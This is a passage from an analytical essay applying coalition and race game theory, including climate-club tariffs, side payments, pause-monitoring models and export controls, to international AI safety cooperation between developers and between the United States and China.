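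A minimum-participation clause makes the same threat by letting the agreement take effect only once a set number of actors have joined. If the clause requires all six, an actor that refuses gets 5.5 and one that signs gets 18. The clause also has the same weakness, because after one refusal the other five would rather drop it and go ahead, and an actor that foresees this can hold out for 25.5. The clause is convincing only if the others would rather abandon the agreement than go ahead one member short, as they would when safety costs 5.5 a unit.

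Members may also hesitate to leave because they expect others to follow. If one member leaves a coalition of five, the remaining four don't hold together either. Another leaves, and the first ends up outside a coalition of three with a payoff of 11.5, down from 13.5. If actors look that far ahead, five of the six hold together, although the sixth still does best by staying out.

### Penalties on outsiders

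The simplest way to enlarge the group is to penalize actors that stay out. In the six-actor example, the penalty has to cancel the gain from leaving, so it must be at least 1.5 to hold four members, 4 to hold five and 7.5 to hold all six. If the penalty works, the members never have to impose it, but they do have to be willing to.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposed such a penalty and estimated its effects. Nordhaus defines a club as a voluntary group whose members share the cost of something they benefit from and can exclude or penalize outsiders with little loss to themselves. Members of his climate club would agree on a minimum price for emitting a ton of carbon dioxide. They would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers, whatever the goods' carbon content, because the tariff is meant to get those countries to join.

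He simulated 15 regions with target carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve the full potential gain from cooperation, and at $50, a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of it. At $100, even a 10% tariff didn't bring in every region. With mid-range tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target because most regions preferred to pay the tariff, which left few members to charge it.

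In one of Nordhaus's examples, the other high-income countries have joined at $25 a ton and the United States is deciding whether to follow. The amounts are the net benefits to the United States, in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on outsiders | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The whole difference comes from trade. The United States loses $15.6 billion to other countries' tariffs if it stays outside the club, and gains $36.7 billion by charging tariffs on non-members if it joins.

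So in this model the members profit from punishing. Nordhaus relies on estimates that a country gains from a small tariff on its imports, and he contrasts this with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which are likely to raise energy prices in Europe. The tariffs reduce world income only slightly. With a 1% tariff and a $25 price, six regions stay out, the tariffs waste $0.4 billion a year, and the club gains $34 billion. He also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and he wants trade law changed to forbid it. This is a strong assumption, since retaliation would reduce the gains that make members willing to punish.

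An AI coalition could withhold chips, computing power or access to the strongest models. These penalties look more like the energy sanctions than the tariffs, because a company that refuses to sell loses the sale. Members would therefore need another reason to carry them out, such as keeping a competitor behind. States already have that reason to impose export controls, but a penalty meant to keep a rival weak gives the rival little reason to join, because it may expect the penalty to continue after it signs.

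### Unequal stakes and side payments

The model assumes identical actors for simplicity. Suppose instead that there are two actors, and that A values each unit of total safety at 3 while B values it at 1. As before, each actor's payoff is the value it places on total safety minus q²/2, where q is its own effort. Acting separately, A chooses an effort of 3 and B an effort of 1. Total safety is then 4, so A's payoff is 12 − 4.5 = 7.5 and B's is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.

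Together they value a unit at 4, so the best joint plan is an effort of 4 from each. A then gets 24 − 8 = 16 and B gets 8 − 8 = 0. The plan adds 5 to their combined payoff, but B won't accept it without a side payment of at least 3.5. A can pay up to 8.5 without ending up worse off than before. If A pays 6, each ends up 2.5 better off.

The side that acts first also risks being cheated. If A pays the 6 first, B can take the money and go back to an effort of 1, which would give it 10.5 instead of 6. If B raises its effort first, A can keep the money. Paying in instalments, each conditional on the work done since the last, reduces what either side can gain by cheating.

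Side payments can also enlarge a coalition of equals if some members bind themselves. Suppose three of the six actors, the founders, commit to staying whatever happens. Each of the other three would get 18 inside a full coalition and 25.5 as the only outsider, so the founders have to pay each of them 7.5 to join. That leaves each founder with 10.5, more than the 7.5 each would get in a coalition of three. This agrees with Carraro's result that transfers funded by the gains from cooperation can bring in every country, but that enlarging the coalition requires some form of commitment. Without it, the founders would leave too. Recruits also do better than founders, so every actor has a reason to wait for someone else to commit first.

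Unequal countries have more to gain from cooperating with each other than equal ones do. McGinty (2007), in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, counts a coalition as stable if its members' total payoff exceeds the sum of what each would get by leaving alone. A coalition of four of the six equal actors fails this test, since its total payoff is 40 and it would need 46. When countries differ, those that can cut pollution cheaply can do more of it and sell pollution permits to the rest, which leaves more to share out. In simulations of 20 unequal nations with a benefit–cost ratio of one, stable coalitions closed 47% of the gap between no cooperation and full cooperation, compared with 5% for equal nations. Measured by payoffs, they closed 72%, compared with 9%.

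Simulations with climate data give less favorable results. Finus reports a model with 12 world regions in which no coalition is stable if any region may join and no region makes payments to others. If members share their joint gain in proportion to their emissions, a coalition of the United States, China, Eastern Europe and the energy exporters becomes stable and achieves about 36% of the possible gain. Sharing rules that favor poor countries, such as equal shares for every person, do worse because they give regions with high emissions less reason to join. None of the six rules Finus compares makes a coalition of all 12 regions stable.

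A coalition can also protect itself by choosing its members. In Finus's simulations, some pairs and trios of similar regions were stable only when newcomers needed the existing members' consent. A region that gains much from a coalition but contributes little will want to join, and may make membership unprofitable for those who contribute more. Several small coalitions also did better in the simulations than a single one. Restricting membership might suit frontier developers, who are free to form a group of companies with similar costs and keep others out, but such a group may exclude the developers whose conduct most worries its members.

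Nordhaus leaves side payments out of his club because he thinks they make coalitions unstable. Suppose three regions divide a surplus of 300 by majority vote. They might start with 100 each, but two of them can do better by agreeing on 110, 110 and 80, and the region with 80 can then tempt one of the others away with a better offer. Some majority can always gain by changing the division. McGinty and Finus avoid this problem by fixing the sharing rule in advance, so their results hold only if the members can resist reopening it. The United States and China would have no third party to defect to if they bargained alone, which is a reason to expect side payments to work better between them than in a large group.

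### Paying a rival in knowledge

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) studies a side payment made in technology. Two states are racing to develop transformative AI, a breakthrough that would change the strategic situation between them. Each discovery along the way brings some benefit, but research occasionally causes failures that harm both states. Under the proposed agreement, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the agreement, both resume racing.

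If the leader agrees to share its discoveries and the laggard agrees to stop experimenting, the leader is sure to arrive first, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, this agreement works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. With a lead of three or more, the leader has so little to fear that it keeps its discoveries to itself. This pattern, which they call the Goldilocks effect, appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would keep racing however far behind it was.

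In the same example, the agreement unexpectedly failed at every distance when losing the race was made less damaging. The laggard was now willing to stop, but the leader no longer minded a race enough to give up what it took to avoid one.

The leader could pay the laggard cash instead of sharing technology. In some cases only cash works, but in others the deal fails. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind every year, until it is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing before then, so the leader would stop paying even earlier, and neither would sign. Sharing technology prevents this by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race. Stafford and Trager find that sharing works better than cash when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

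An agreement between the two states doesn't require perfect monitoring. If the laggard can do research in secret, the agreement may still hold, for example when transformative AI is likely to take a long time or failures are very damaging. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can instead agree on a fixed schedule of transfers. This arrangement is more fragile because the laggard can't tell whether a leader that misses a transfer is cheating or has had bad luck in its research and has nothing new to hand over.

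The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a historical example of offering benefits to enlarge a group. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that didn't have it. Many of those states refused to accept a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states with nothing in return, and from 1967 the two powers added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. US intelligence had judged in 1958 that some of the objecting countries could build a bomb within a decade, so there was a real threat that they would. The record since is mixed. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but some studies find that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek them.

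For AI safety, the main limitation is that only the laggard holds back. The leader continues toward transformative AI, and the model does not include a choice about how carefully the leader proceeds. The leader also cannot take back what it has shared if the laggard later returns to the race.

### Sharing the prize

Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give away a large part of any extremely large profits from AI, which reduces the winner's reward. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly so that more people would share in the wealth. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added it to the 2016 race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

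In the earlier example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level was its lead divided by the enmity, or 0.3. Now let both firms pledge 75% of the prize to causes they value at 80 cents for every dollar they would have kept. Much of the prize then goes to the same causes whoever wins, so losing hurts less. In Bova and colleagues' formula, the pledge multiplies enmity by

(1 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.29.

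Because 0.29 is less than the lead of 0.3, the leader can adopt full safety. Although the leader gives away most of its winnings, its expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.85, and its rival's rises from zero to 0.6.

Bova and colleagues find that firms gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous, whereas in the six-actor example the temptation to leave is greatest where cooperation would achieve most. They avoid free-riding with a minimum-participation clause, under which the pledge binds the winner only if every competitor has signed, so one determined holdout can block it. They also acknowledge that a firm with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to make it pay, so the pledge could become unenforceable just when it came due.

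### When the least careful actor decides the outcome

In the six-actor example, one actor's effort can make up for another's neglect, but some kinds of safety depend on the smallest contribution. A sea wall, for example, protects a town only as well as its lowest section does. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer named public goods of this kind "weakest link" goods. AI safety is partly a weakest-link good if one careless developer can release a system that harms everyone.

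The result changes if costs stay the same but each of the six actors gets 6 times the lowest effort among them. If all choose an effort of 6, each gets 36 − 18 = 18, as in the full coalition above. An actor that cuts its effort to 1 now lowers everyone's payoff and gets 5.5 itself, instead of the 25.5 it would have got before. In this six-player version of the stag hunt, no actor gains by free-riding, but none gains by being more careful than the others either, so the six can also get stuck at any lower common level.

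The problem is an actor that cares less than the rest. If the sixth actor values each unit of the lowest effort at 1 instead of 6, it stops at an effort of 1, and the other five can get no more than 5.5 each. It would need a side payment of 12.5 to raise its effort to 6, but each of the other five would gain 12.5 from the change, so they could cover the payment with 2.5 apiece. Leaving out one reluctant actor does far more harm here than in the first example, so paying that actor to take part is correspondingly more worthwhile.

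Other safety work needs to be done only once. If one company finds a better way to test models and publishes it, everyone can use it. A coalition helps with such work mainly by letting members share the cost.

### A danger line that nobody can locate

The threat of a shared catastrophe can also remove the temptation to free-ride if everyone knows what would trigger it. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett 2013) shows that countries can easily coordinate to stay clear of a known threshold when avoiding the catastrophe is worth enough to them relative to the cost. If it is worth less, treaties typically achieve only modest emissions cuts. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't change these results, but uncertainty about where the threshold lies normally causes coordination to collapse.

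For example, six actors must together contribute 12 units, at a cost of 1 per unit, to prevent a catastrophe in which each would lose 10. If each contributes 2, nobody wants to contribute less, because they would save at most 2 and lose 10. Nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, because providing all 12 units alone would cost an actor more than the catastrophe would. The results are the same if the loss is equally likely to be 5 or 15, because the average is still 10.

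Now suppose the amount needed could be anything from 6 to 18, with equal probability. Within that range, each extra unit reduces the chance of catastrophe by a twelfth. That reduction is worth 5 to the six actors together but only 0.83 to the one that contributes the unit, which is less than the 1 it gives up. Each actor would rather let the others contribute, so contributions fall to nothing. If the range were narrower, from 8 to 16, a unit would be worth 1.25 to its contributor, and the group could again avoid the catastrophe.

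*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the idea on people. According to Science News' *Game theory suggests current climate negotiations won’t avert catastrophe*, groups that had to pay 150 chips into a common pool to avert disaster almost always did so. When the players didn't know exactly how many chips they needed, cooperation broke down. As in Barrett's theory, uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect.

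AI looks much more like the second case, because nobody can say at what level of capability a system would escape control, and developers disagree about whether they are close. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves by a known safety threshold, which real firms don't have. An agreement can set a limit, such as an amount of computing power, but a company that thinks the danger lies well beyond that limit will still be tempted to cross it. Research that narrows the range of plausible estimates of where the danger begins could therefore do more for cooperation than further warnings about how terrible the disaster would be.

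### When outsiders are also competitors

In the environmental models, an outsider benefits from the members' efforts without taking anything from them. An AI developer that stays out also competes with the members for customers, staff and the lead. We can add this competition to the six-actor example by assuming that each unit of safety effort costs an actor half a unit in lost business, which its five rivals share equally.

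With competition, an actor on its own makes an effort of 0.5 instead of 1, and with no agreement each actor gets 2.9 instead of 5.5. Full cooperation is still worth 18 to each, because no one takes business from anyone else when all make the same effort. A coalition of three still holds, though its members would do equally well by leaving. The penalties needed to hold coalitions of four, five and six together rise by about a fifth, to 1.8, 4.8 and 9.1. Competition therefore increases both the gain from a full agreement and the temptation to stay out of it.

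The coalition of three survives because its members can reduce their effort slightly to allow for the competition. They could not do this under a fixed commitment, such as a set program of audits and delays. The third member, which is otherwise indifferent between staying and leaving, would then leave if it lost any business to outsiders. A pair would also break up if each member lost more than 0.5, which is all each gains by cooperating. If outsiders also speed up in response, they offset part of the safety gained through the members' efforts, which economists call leakage.

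The small number of actors is more encouraging. If only the United States and China matter, a coalition of two includes every relevant actor. In the original model with n = 2, each gets a payoff of 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by leaving, so the agreement is stable.

This seems to contradict the two-player prisoner's dilemma because coalition models take compliance for granted. As Finus points out, they model whether a country will join and assume that it then does what it promised. An actor that leaves openly loses some of the benefit because the remaining members reduce their effort, but one that stays and cheats in secret avoids that loss. In the full coalition of six, a member that secretly cut its effort to 1 would get 30.5 until the others found out, compared with 25.5 for leaving and 18 for keeping its word. Deterring cheating would therefore take a penalty of at least 12.5, compared with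 7.5 for deterring leaving, and a larger one if the others might never notice.

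## What happens when outsiders keep racing

Even if every member of a coalition keeps its promises, leakage to outsiders can undo much of the safety gained. If members cut their work on dangerous capabilities by 10 units and outsiders add 3, leakage is 30% and the total falls by only 7 units.

Members' restraint can help outsiders in several ways. Customers who want the most capable product may switch to a developer that is still releasing new ones, and their money helps pay for its next model. Researchers may move there too. If members buy fewer chips, chips become cheaper for everyone else. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also warned investors in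 its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

A larger danger is that a less careful outsider overtakes the coalition and is the first to build a system that can cause a disaster. In that case, the slowdown may have made a disaster more likely.

### When a one-sided pause still lowers risk

Suppose a careful leader has a 90% chance of being the first to build such a system and, if it is first, a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A less careful follower has the remaining 10% chance of being first and, if it is, a 40% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 22%.

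The leader now pauses to work on safety. This halves its own figure to 10% but gives the follower time to catch up.

| Leader's chance of being first after the pause | Risk from leader | Risk from follower | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 4% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 12% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 6% | 16% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 20% | 25% |

The break-even is 0.6. A pause lowers the total risk as long as the leader keeps more than a certain fraction of its original chance of being first. That fraction is

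(f − b) / (f − a),

where f is the follower's probability of causing a disaster if it is first, and b and a are the leader's before and after the pause. Here it is 0.20/0.30, or two thirds. If the follower's figure were 80%, the fraction would be 86%, and the pause would backfire once the leader's chance fell below 0.77. If it were 25%, the leader's chance could fall as low as 0.3. A leader that thinks its rival is reckless therefore has less room to pause, and a government that exaggerates its rival's recklessness will reject pauses that would have helped.

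The calculation leaves out three things, one of which is that safety methods can spread to outsiders. If the leader publishes what it learns during the pause and this cuts the follower's figure to 30%, the break-even falls to 0.4.

The calculation also assumes that the danger ends once one side finishes the race. If the other side can still cause a disaster when it finishes later, the order no longer matters. If the two risks are independent, the total risk is 52% without the pause and 46% with it. Under this assumption the pause always helps, but the remaining risk is far higher than any in the table.

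The third omission is that a follower may depend on the leader's research, in which case it slows down when the leader does.

### Followers who learn from the leader

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it brings less and less as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops when it is ahead by G, the follower catches up after

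ln(1 + δG/r) / δ months,

where r is the monthly progress from the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. By this formula, a follower that is six months behind and owes 80% of its progress to the leader needs about 12 months to catch up. If it relied entirely on its own research, it would need only six.

There is some evidence that Chinese developers depend on American ones in this way. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The research group Epoch AI puts the actual gap at about seven months. IFP attributes about 6.5 months of the difference to distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

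On these figures, ChinaTalk argues that limits on American computing power or research methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies kept building but held back their releases for longer, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy, and the real gap might widen. ChinaTalk also predicts that American companies would lose revenue, though probably not all of it to Chinese companies.

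The distillation figure is rough because IFP had little evidence to calibrate it. The dependence may also be weakening. Anthropic claims early evidence shows that its new defenses cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but more of their remaining progress will be their own and won't slow when American developers do.

The timing of a slowdown matters too. In Gan's main scenario, a race at full speed carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses for a year at the start and keeps working on safety, the risk falls to 29%. Capping the leader's monthly risk instead raises the global risk to 97%. The cap lowers the risk from the leader alone from 75% to 65%, but it slows the leader most when models are near their most capable, which lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. Spreading the slowdown over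 the whole period, by limiting capability research to 5% of computing power and giving safety 25%, brings the global risk to 41%.

These results also depend on the danger ending with the first arrival. If both countries continue to the end, the year-long pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. Gan took the scenario's main numbers from forecasters' judgments and does not present them as estimates.

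### How long a joint pause can last

If both countries pause, neither loses ground. But if each keeps adding computing power during the pause, a follower that cheats later can overtake the leader sooner, which Gan calls the agreement's clock. In the main scenario, a follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to overtake the leader. After two years of compliance, it would need only 5.7 months, even though the gap between the two countries' models had not changed.

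The paper uses a game to examine when time pressure prevents an agreement. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring and then choose whether to comply or secretly advance. A country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own program, which returns both to a race. In the main example, before monitoring costs, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a joint pause and 1 from a race. A country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2, and the other gets 0.6.

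Monitoring has to pass two tests:

- **Compliance.** Cheating pays 3.2 if it succeeds and 1 if the other country responds in time. For it to be worth no more than the 2.5 from complying, the chance of timely discovery has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring this takes.
- **Participation.** Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring.

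| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to overtake | Monitoring cost to each country | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If a country needs two months to restart, the agreement can last only until month 10.9. A verified promise that the follower will match the leader's safety research extends it to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model also required cheating to be detected soon enough, but the longest workable delay stayed the same, whereas here it gets shorter every month.

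The dates mean little because Gan had no evidence for the payoffs or the cost of monitoring. A 32% chance of timely discovery makes cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheats will still succeed 68% of the time. The game also counts being overtaken at any point as a strategic defeat. In the main scenario, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting.

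The threat to restart the race also has to be believable. It is with the payoffs above, because racing brings 1 and waiting only 0.6. But if a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart it, and a follower that knows this has no reason to fear being caught. Cooperation then becomes possible only at month 6.1, once safety research has made a race survivable enough for the leader to restart it, and ends at month 10.4. Greater danger gives both countries more reason to want an agreement, but it can also make one harder to enforce.

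### What a defector gains under different designs

A simpler model appears in Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose adding a secure processor to AI chips that could either prove what the chips had been doing or prevent them from doing certain things. To judge whether states would keep to agreements built on such chips, they set the value of mutual compliance at 1. Winning a race is worth W, and both losing it and a catastrophe are worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first state to defect would win, defecting is worth

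W × (1 − d) × p.

The agreement is stable if this is less than 1. With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, a state has to be more than 74% sure of winning before it gains by defecting. If winning is worth 2, 56% is enough. By the same formula, no head start makes defection worthwhile once d exceeds 1 − 1/W, which is one third when W is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/W, which doesn't follow from their own condition.)

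They compare two designs. Under a verification-only agreement, the chips report what they do but don't block anything, so a state that discovers a breach can respond at once. This keeps p close to 50%, and defecting is worth about 0.68 with the numbers above. The drawback is that both sides have many unrestricted chips, which they could immediately use for the most dangerous work if the agreement collapsed.

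Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work. This makes cheating harder, but a state that got around the block would be competing against rivals whose chips were still restricted. If that advantage raised p to 80%, defecting would be worth 1.08, and the agreement would be less stable despite being harder to break.

The same calculation applies to a leader deciding whether to sign. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would refuse if d were 10%, but would sign if d were 20%, because racing would then be worth only 0.96. The laggard could also offer concessions to make signing worth more to the leader.

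Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that it is unrealistic to treat losing to a rival state as no better than a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% threshold would fall to 68%. The model also holds p constant during an agreement, whereas Gan's clock implies that p would rise as computing power grew and a defector needed less time to get ahead.

### Can a lead pay for a slowdown?

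Amodei wants democracies to respond to the danger from outsiders by getting as far ahead of them as possible, then using some of the lead for safety. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's September 2026 argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian countries, above all China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

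The size of the lead is therefore crucial. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Amodei says that American companies are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. He gave these figures to explain why a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model was substantial.

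Other estimates mostly fall at or below the low end of Amodei's range. Epoch's average is about seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the gap at only three to six months, despite crediting the United States with five times China's computing power. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts it at "several months or more". But Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often use their best models internally for months first. ChinaTalk's analysis adds two months for this, which brings the gap to about nine. A full year's lead would be unusual on any of these measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks Amodei understates the American advantage, especially because China might struggle to advance the frontier once it had caught up.

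Even an accurate figure for the lead over China would not show how long the United States could safely slow down. If Chinese developers depend on American research as much as Gan assumes, a six-month lead would allow a 12-month pause. American developers can use the lead over China only if they slow down together. If Anthropic slows down alone, it first uses up its lead over OpenAI and Google, which is at most a few months.

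Export controls seem to have held China back. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that they make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. But Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* concedes that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" on model intelligence, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

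#### The case against relying on exclusion

One objection to exclusion is that it hardens the rivalry. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in retaliation for American restrictions on semiconductors (Hindustan Times, *San Francisco Declaration*). When Amodei called for further curbs in September 2026, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published criticism of them as hostile and groundless, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). This criticism shows how Chinese state media present the controls, but not how officials would bargain in private. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that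 Amodei wants.

Another objection is that a country cut off from foreign chips will learn to make its own. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to catch up in chip production over about ten years, and to stay close in the meantime by copying American advances and smuggling in chips. So far, the hardware gap appears to be growing. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that Anthropic cites an analysis putting Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Huawei's output could still be rising, because Nvidia's is growing so fast, and two years of figures are weak evidence about whether a ten-year plan will work.

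Qian doubts that the United States would ever use its lead to slow down. Several people in Washington told her they would be more comfortable with pacing if America were further ahead, but none could say how far ahead would be enough. She attributes this to anxiety about China, which leads people to treat China's strengths in other fields as signs that it is about to win in AI. If no lead ever feels safe, the policy will produce export controls without any slowdown.

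A lead also affects a joint agreement in two opposite ways. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats needs longer to overtake the leader if it starts further behind, which leaves more time to respond. But if the leader expects to end a race with 55% of the control over AI instead of 50%, the follower gains less from a pause, and the last workable date for one is month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. Export controls could therefore make it safer for the United States to slow down alone while giving China less reason to join.

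### Pax Silica, a coalition built on supply chains

Export controls are more effective if the other countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment cooperate. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs for AI. The founding group included Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. By June 2026, the coalition had at least 21 members, counting the European Union as one, according to the list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

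Pax Silica may grow more easily than the safety coalitions in the earlier models because it can reserve many of its benefits, such as trusted suppliers and access to technology, for members. A country that stays out may therefore lose business.

On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed on the kinds of technology and infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on and declared protecting them a shared endeavor. They also resolved to set up working groups, with five proposed on pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, safe harbors and security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. The Netherlands was not among the ten, although the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that chipmakers can hardly do without.

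In the declaration, security means keeping technology and infrastructure out of hostile hands. The State Department's summary mentions no duty to test models, slow their training or report accidents. The working group on security and resilience could take up these matters, but the summary doesn't require it to. In June, 35 countries had signed a separate Pax Silica declaration that committed them to favor pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

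Pax Silica could still support a slowdown by making it harder for outsiders to catch up, which would reduce leakage. But its members have agreed only to protect their lead over outsiders, and none has promised to use any of that lead for safety.

### When pooling resources raises the risk

Cooperation between developers can make AI more dangerous if it brings powerful systems sooner. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models laboratories that share computing power, data and research results. Both partners gain, but they also deploy earlier, which leaves less time for safety research.

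In the model, the chance that a system is unsafe after t years of safety research is exp(−λt), where λ is how fast researchers learn to make it safe. If λ is 0.5, four years of research leave a 13.5% risk. If two laboratories pool their resources and deploy after three years instead, the risk rises to 22.3%. If a disaster would do 100 units of damage, the expected damage rises by 8.8 units. The laboratories ignore most of this damage because it falls on other people.

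Kapelko proposes a matchmaker that arranges such deals and charges a fee equal to the damage they add. The two laboratories would pay the 8.8 fee if pooling were worth 20 to them, but not if it were worth only 5. The matchmaker spends the fees on safety research, and in this example, raising λ by a third would make up for the lost year.

Participation is voluntary, so the fee has to be lower than both the gain from pooling and the cost of arranging a deal privately. Kapelko expects this to be easy, because private deals between rivals are expensive to negotiate and verify, and the matchmaker could bar anyone who bypassed it from later deals. But the fee rises with the size of the possible disaster, so the scheme could fail when the danger is greatest. If the disaster in the example cost 1,000 instead of 100, the fee would be 88, far more than the 20 the laboratories gain. They would then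 give up the deal or, if they could arrange it themselves for less than 20, pool their resources without paying the fee.

The scheme also requires the research it funds to improve safety without making AI more capable. If too much of that research also speeds up development, the pooled resources and the fee from each deal both shorten the time available for safety work. Kapelko proves that arranging more deals cannot then make the scheme work.

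## Which issues rival states agree on

The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They have not agreed on any limit to the models that either country may train. Rivals find an issue easier to settle when three conditions hold:

1. Both lose from the same event, so neither can leave the damage to the other.
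2. Cooperation reveals little about what either side's systems can do.
3. Each can see whether the other complies, or doesn't need to see it because a breach would gain the other side little.

| Issue | Same loss for both? | Little revealed? | Compliance visible, or no need to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Yes | Yes | Not visible, but little need to check |
| Misuse by non-state groups | Mostly | Yes, for general warnings | Little need to check |
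| Incident warnings | Yes, if the incident crosses borders | Partly | Only if the other side notices the incident |
| Shared evaluation methods | Yes | Depends on the test | Little need to check |
| Limits on training | Disputed | No | Hard to see, and necessary to check |

A nuclear war started by a faulty system would devastate both countries, and a promise to keep a person in charge of launch decisions reveals nothing about either side's AI. Neither government can inspect the other's command software, but leaders have their own reason to keep the promise, because handing the launch decision to a machine would mean giving up control of the most important decision they could face. Even so, a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want to be able to retaliate automatically, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for that purpose.

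Both governments would also suffer if terrorists used AI to make a pathogen, and each already wants to stop such groups on its own territory. Xi told Trump in September 2026 that their countries should work together against misuse of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Cooperating against cyberattacks is harder, because the attackers may work for a government or operate with its tolerance. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a continued American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

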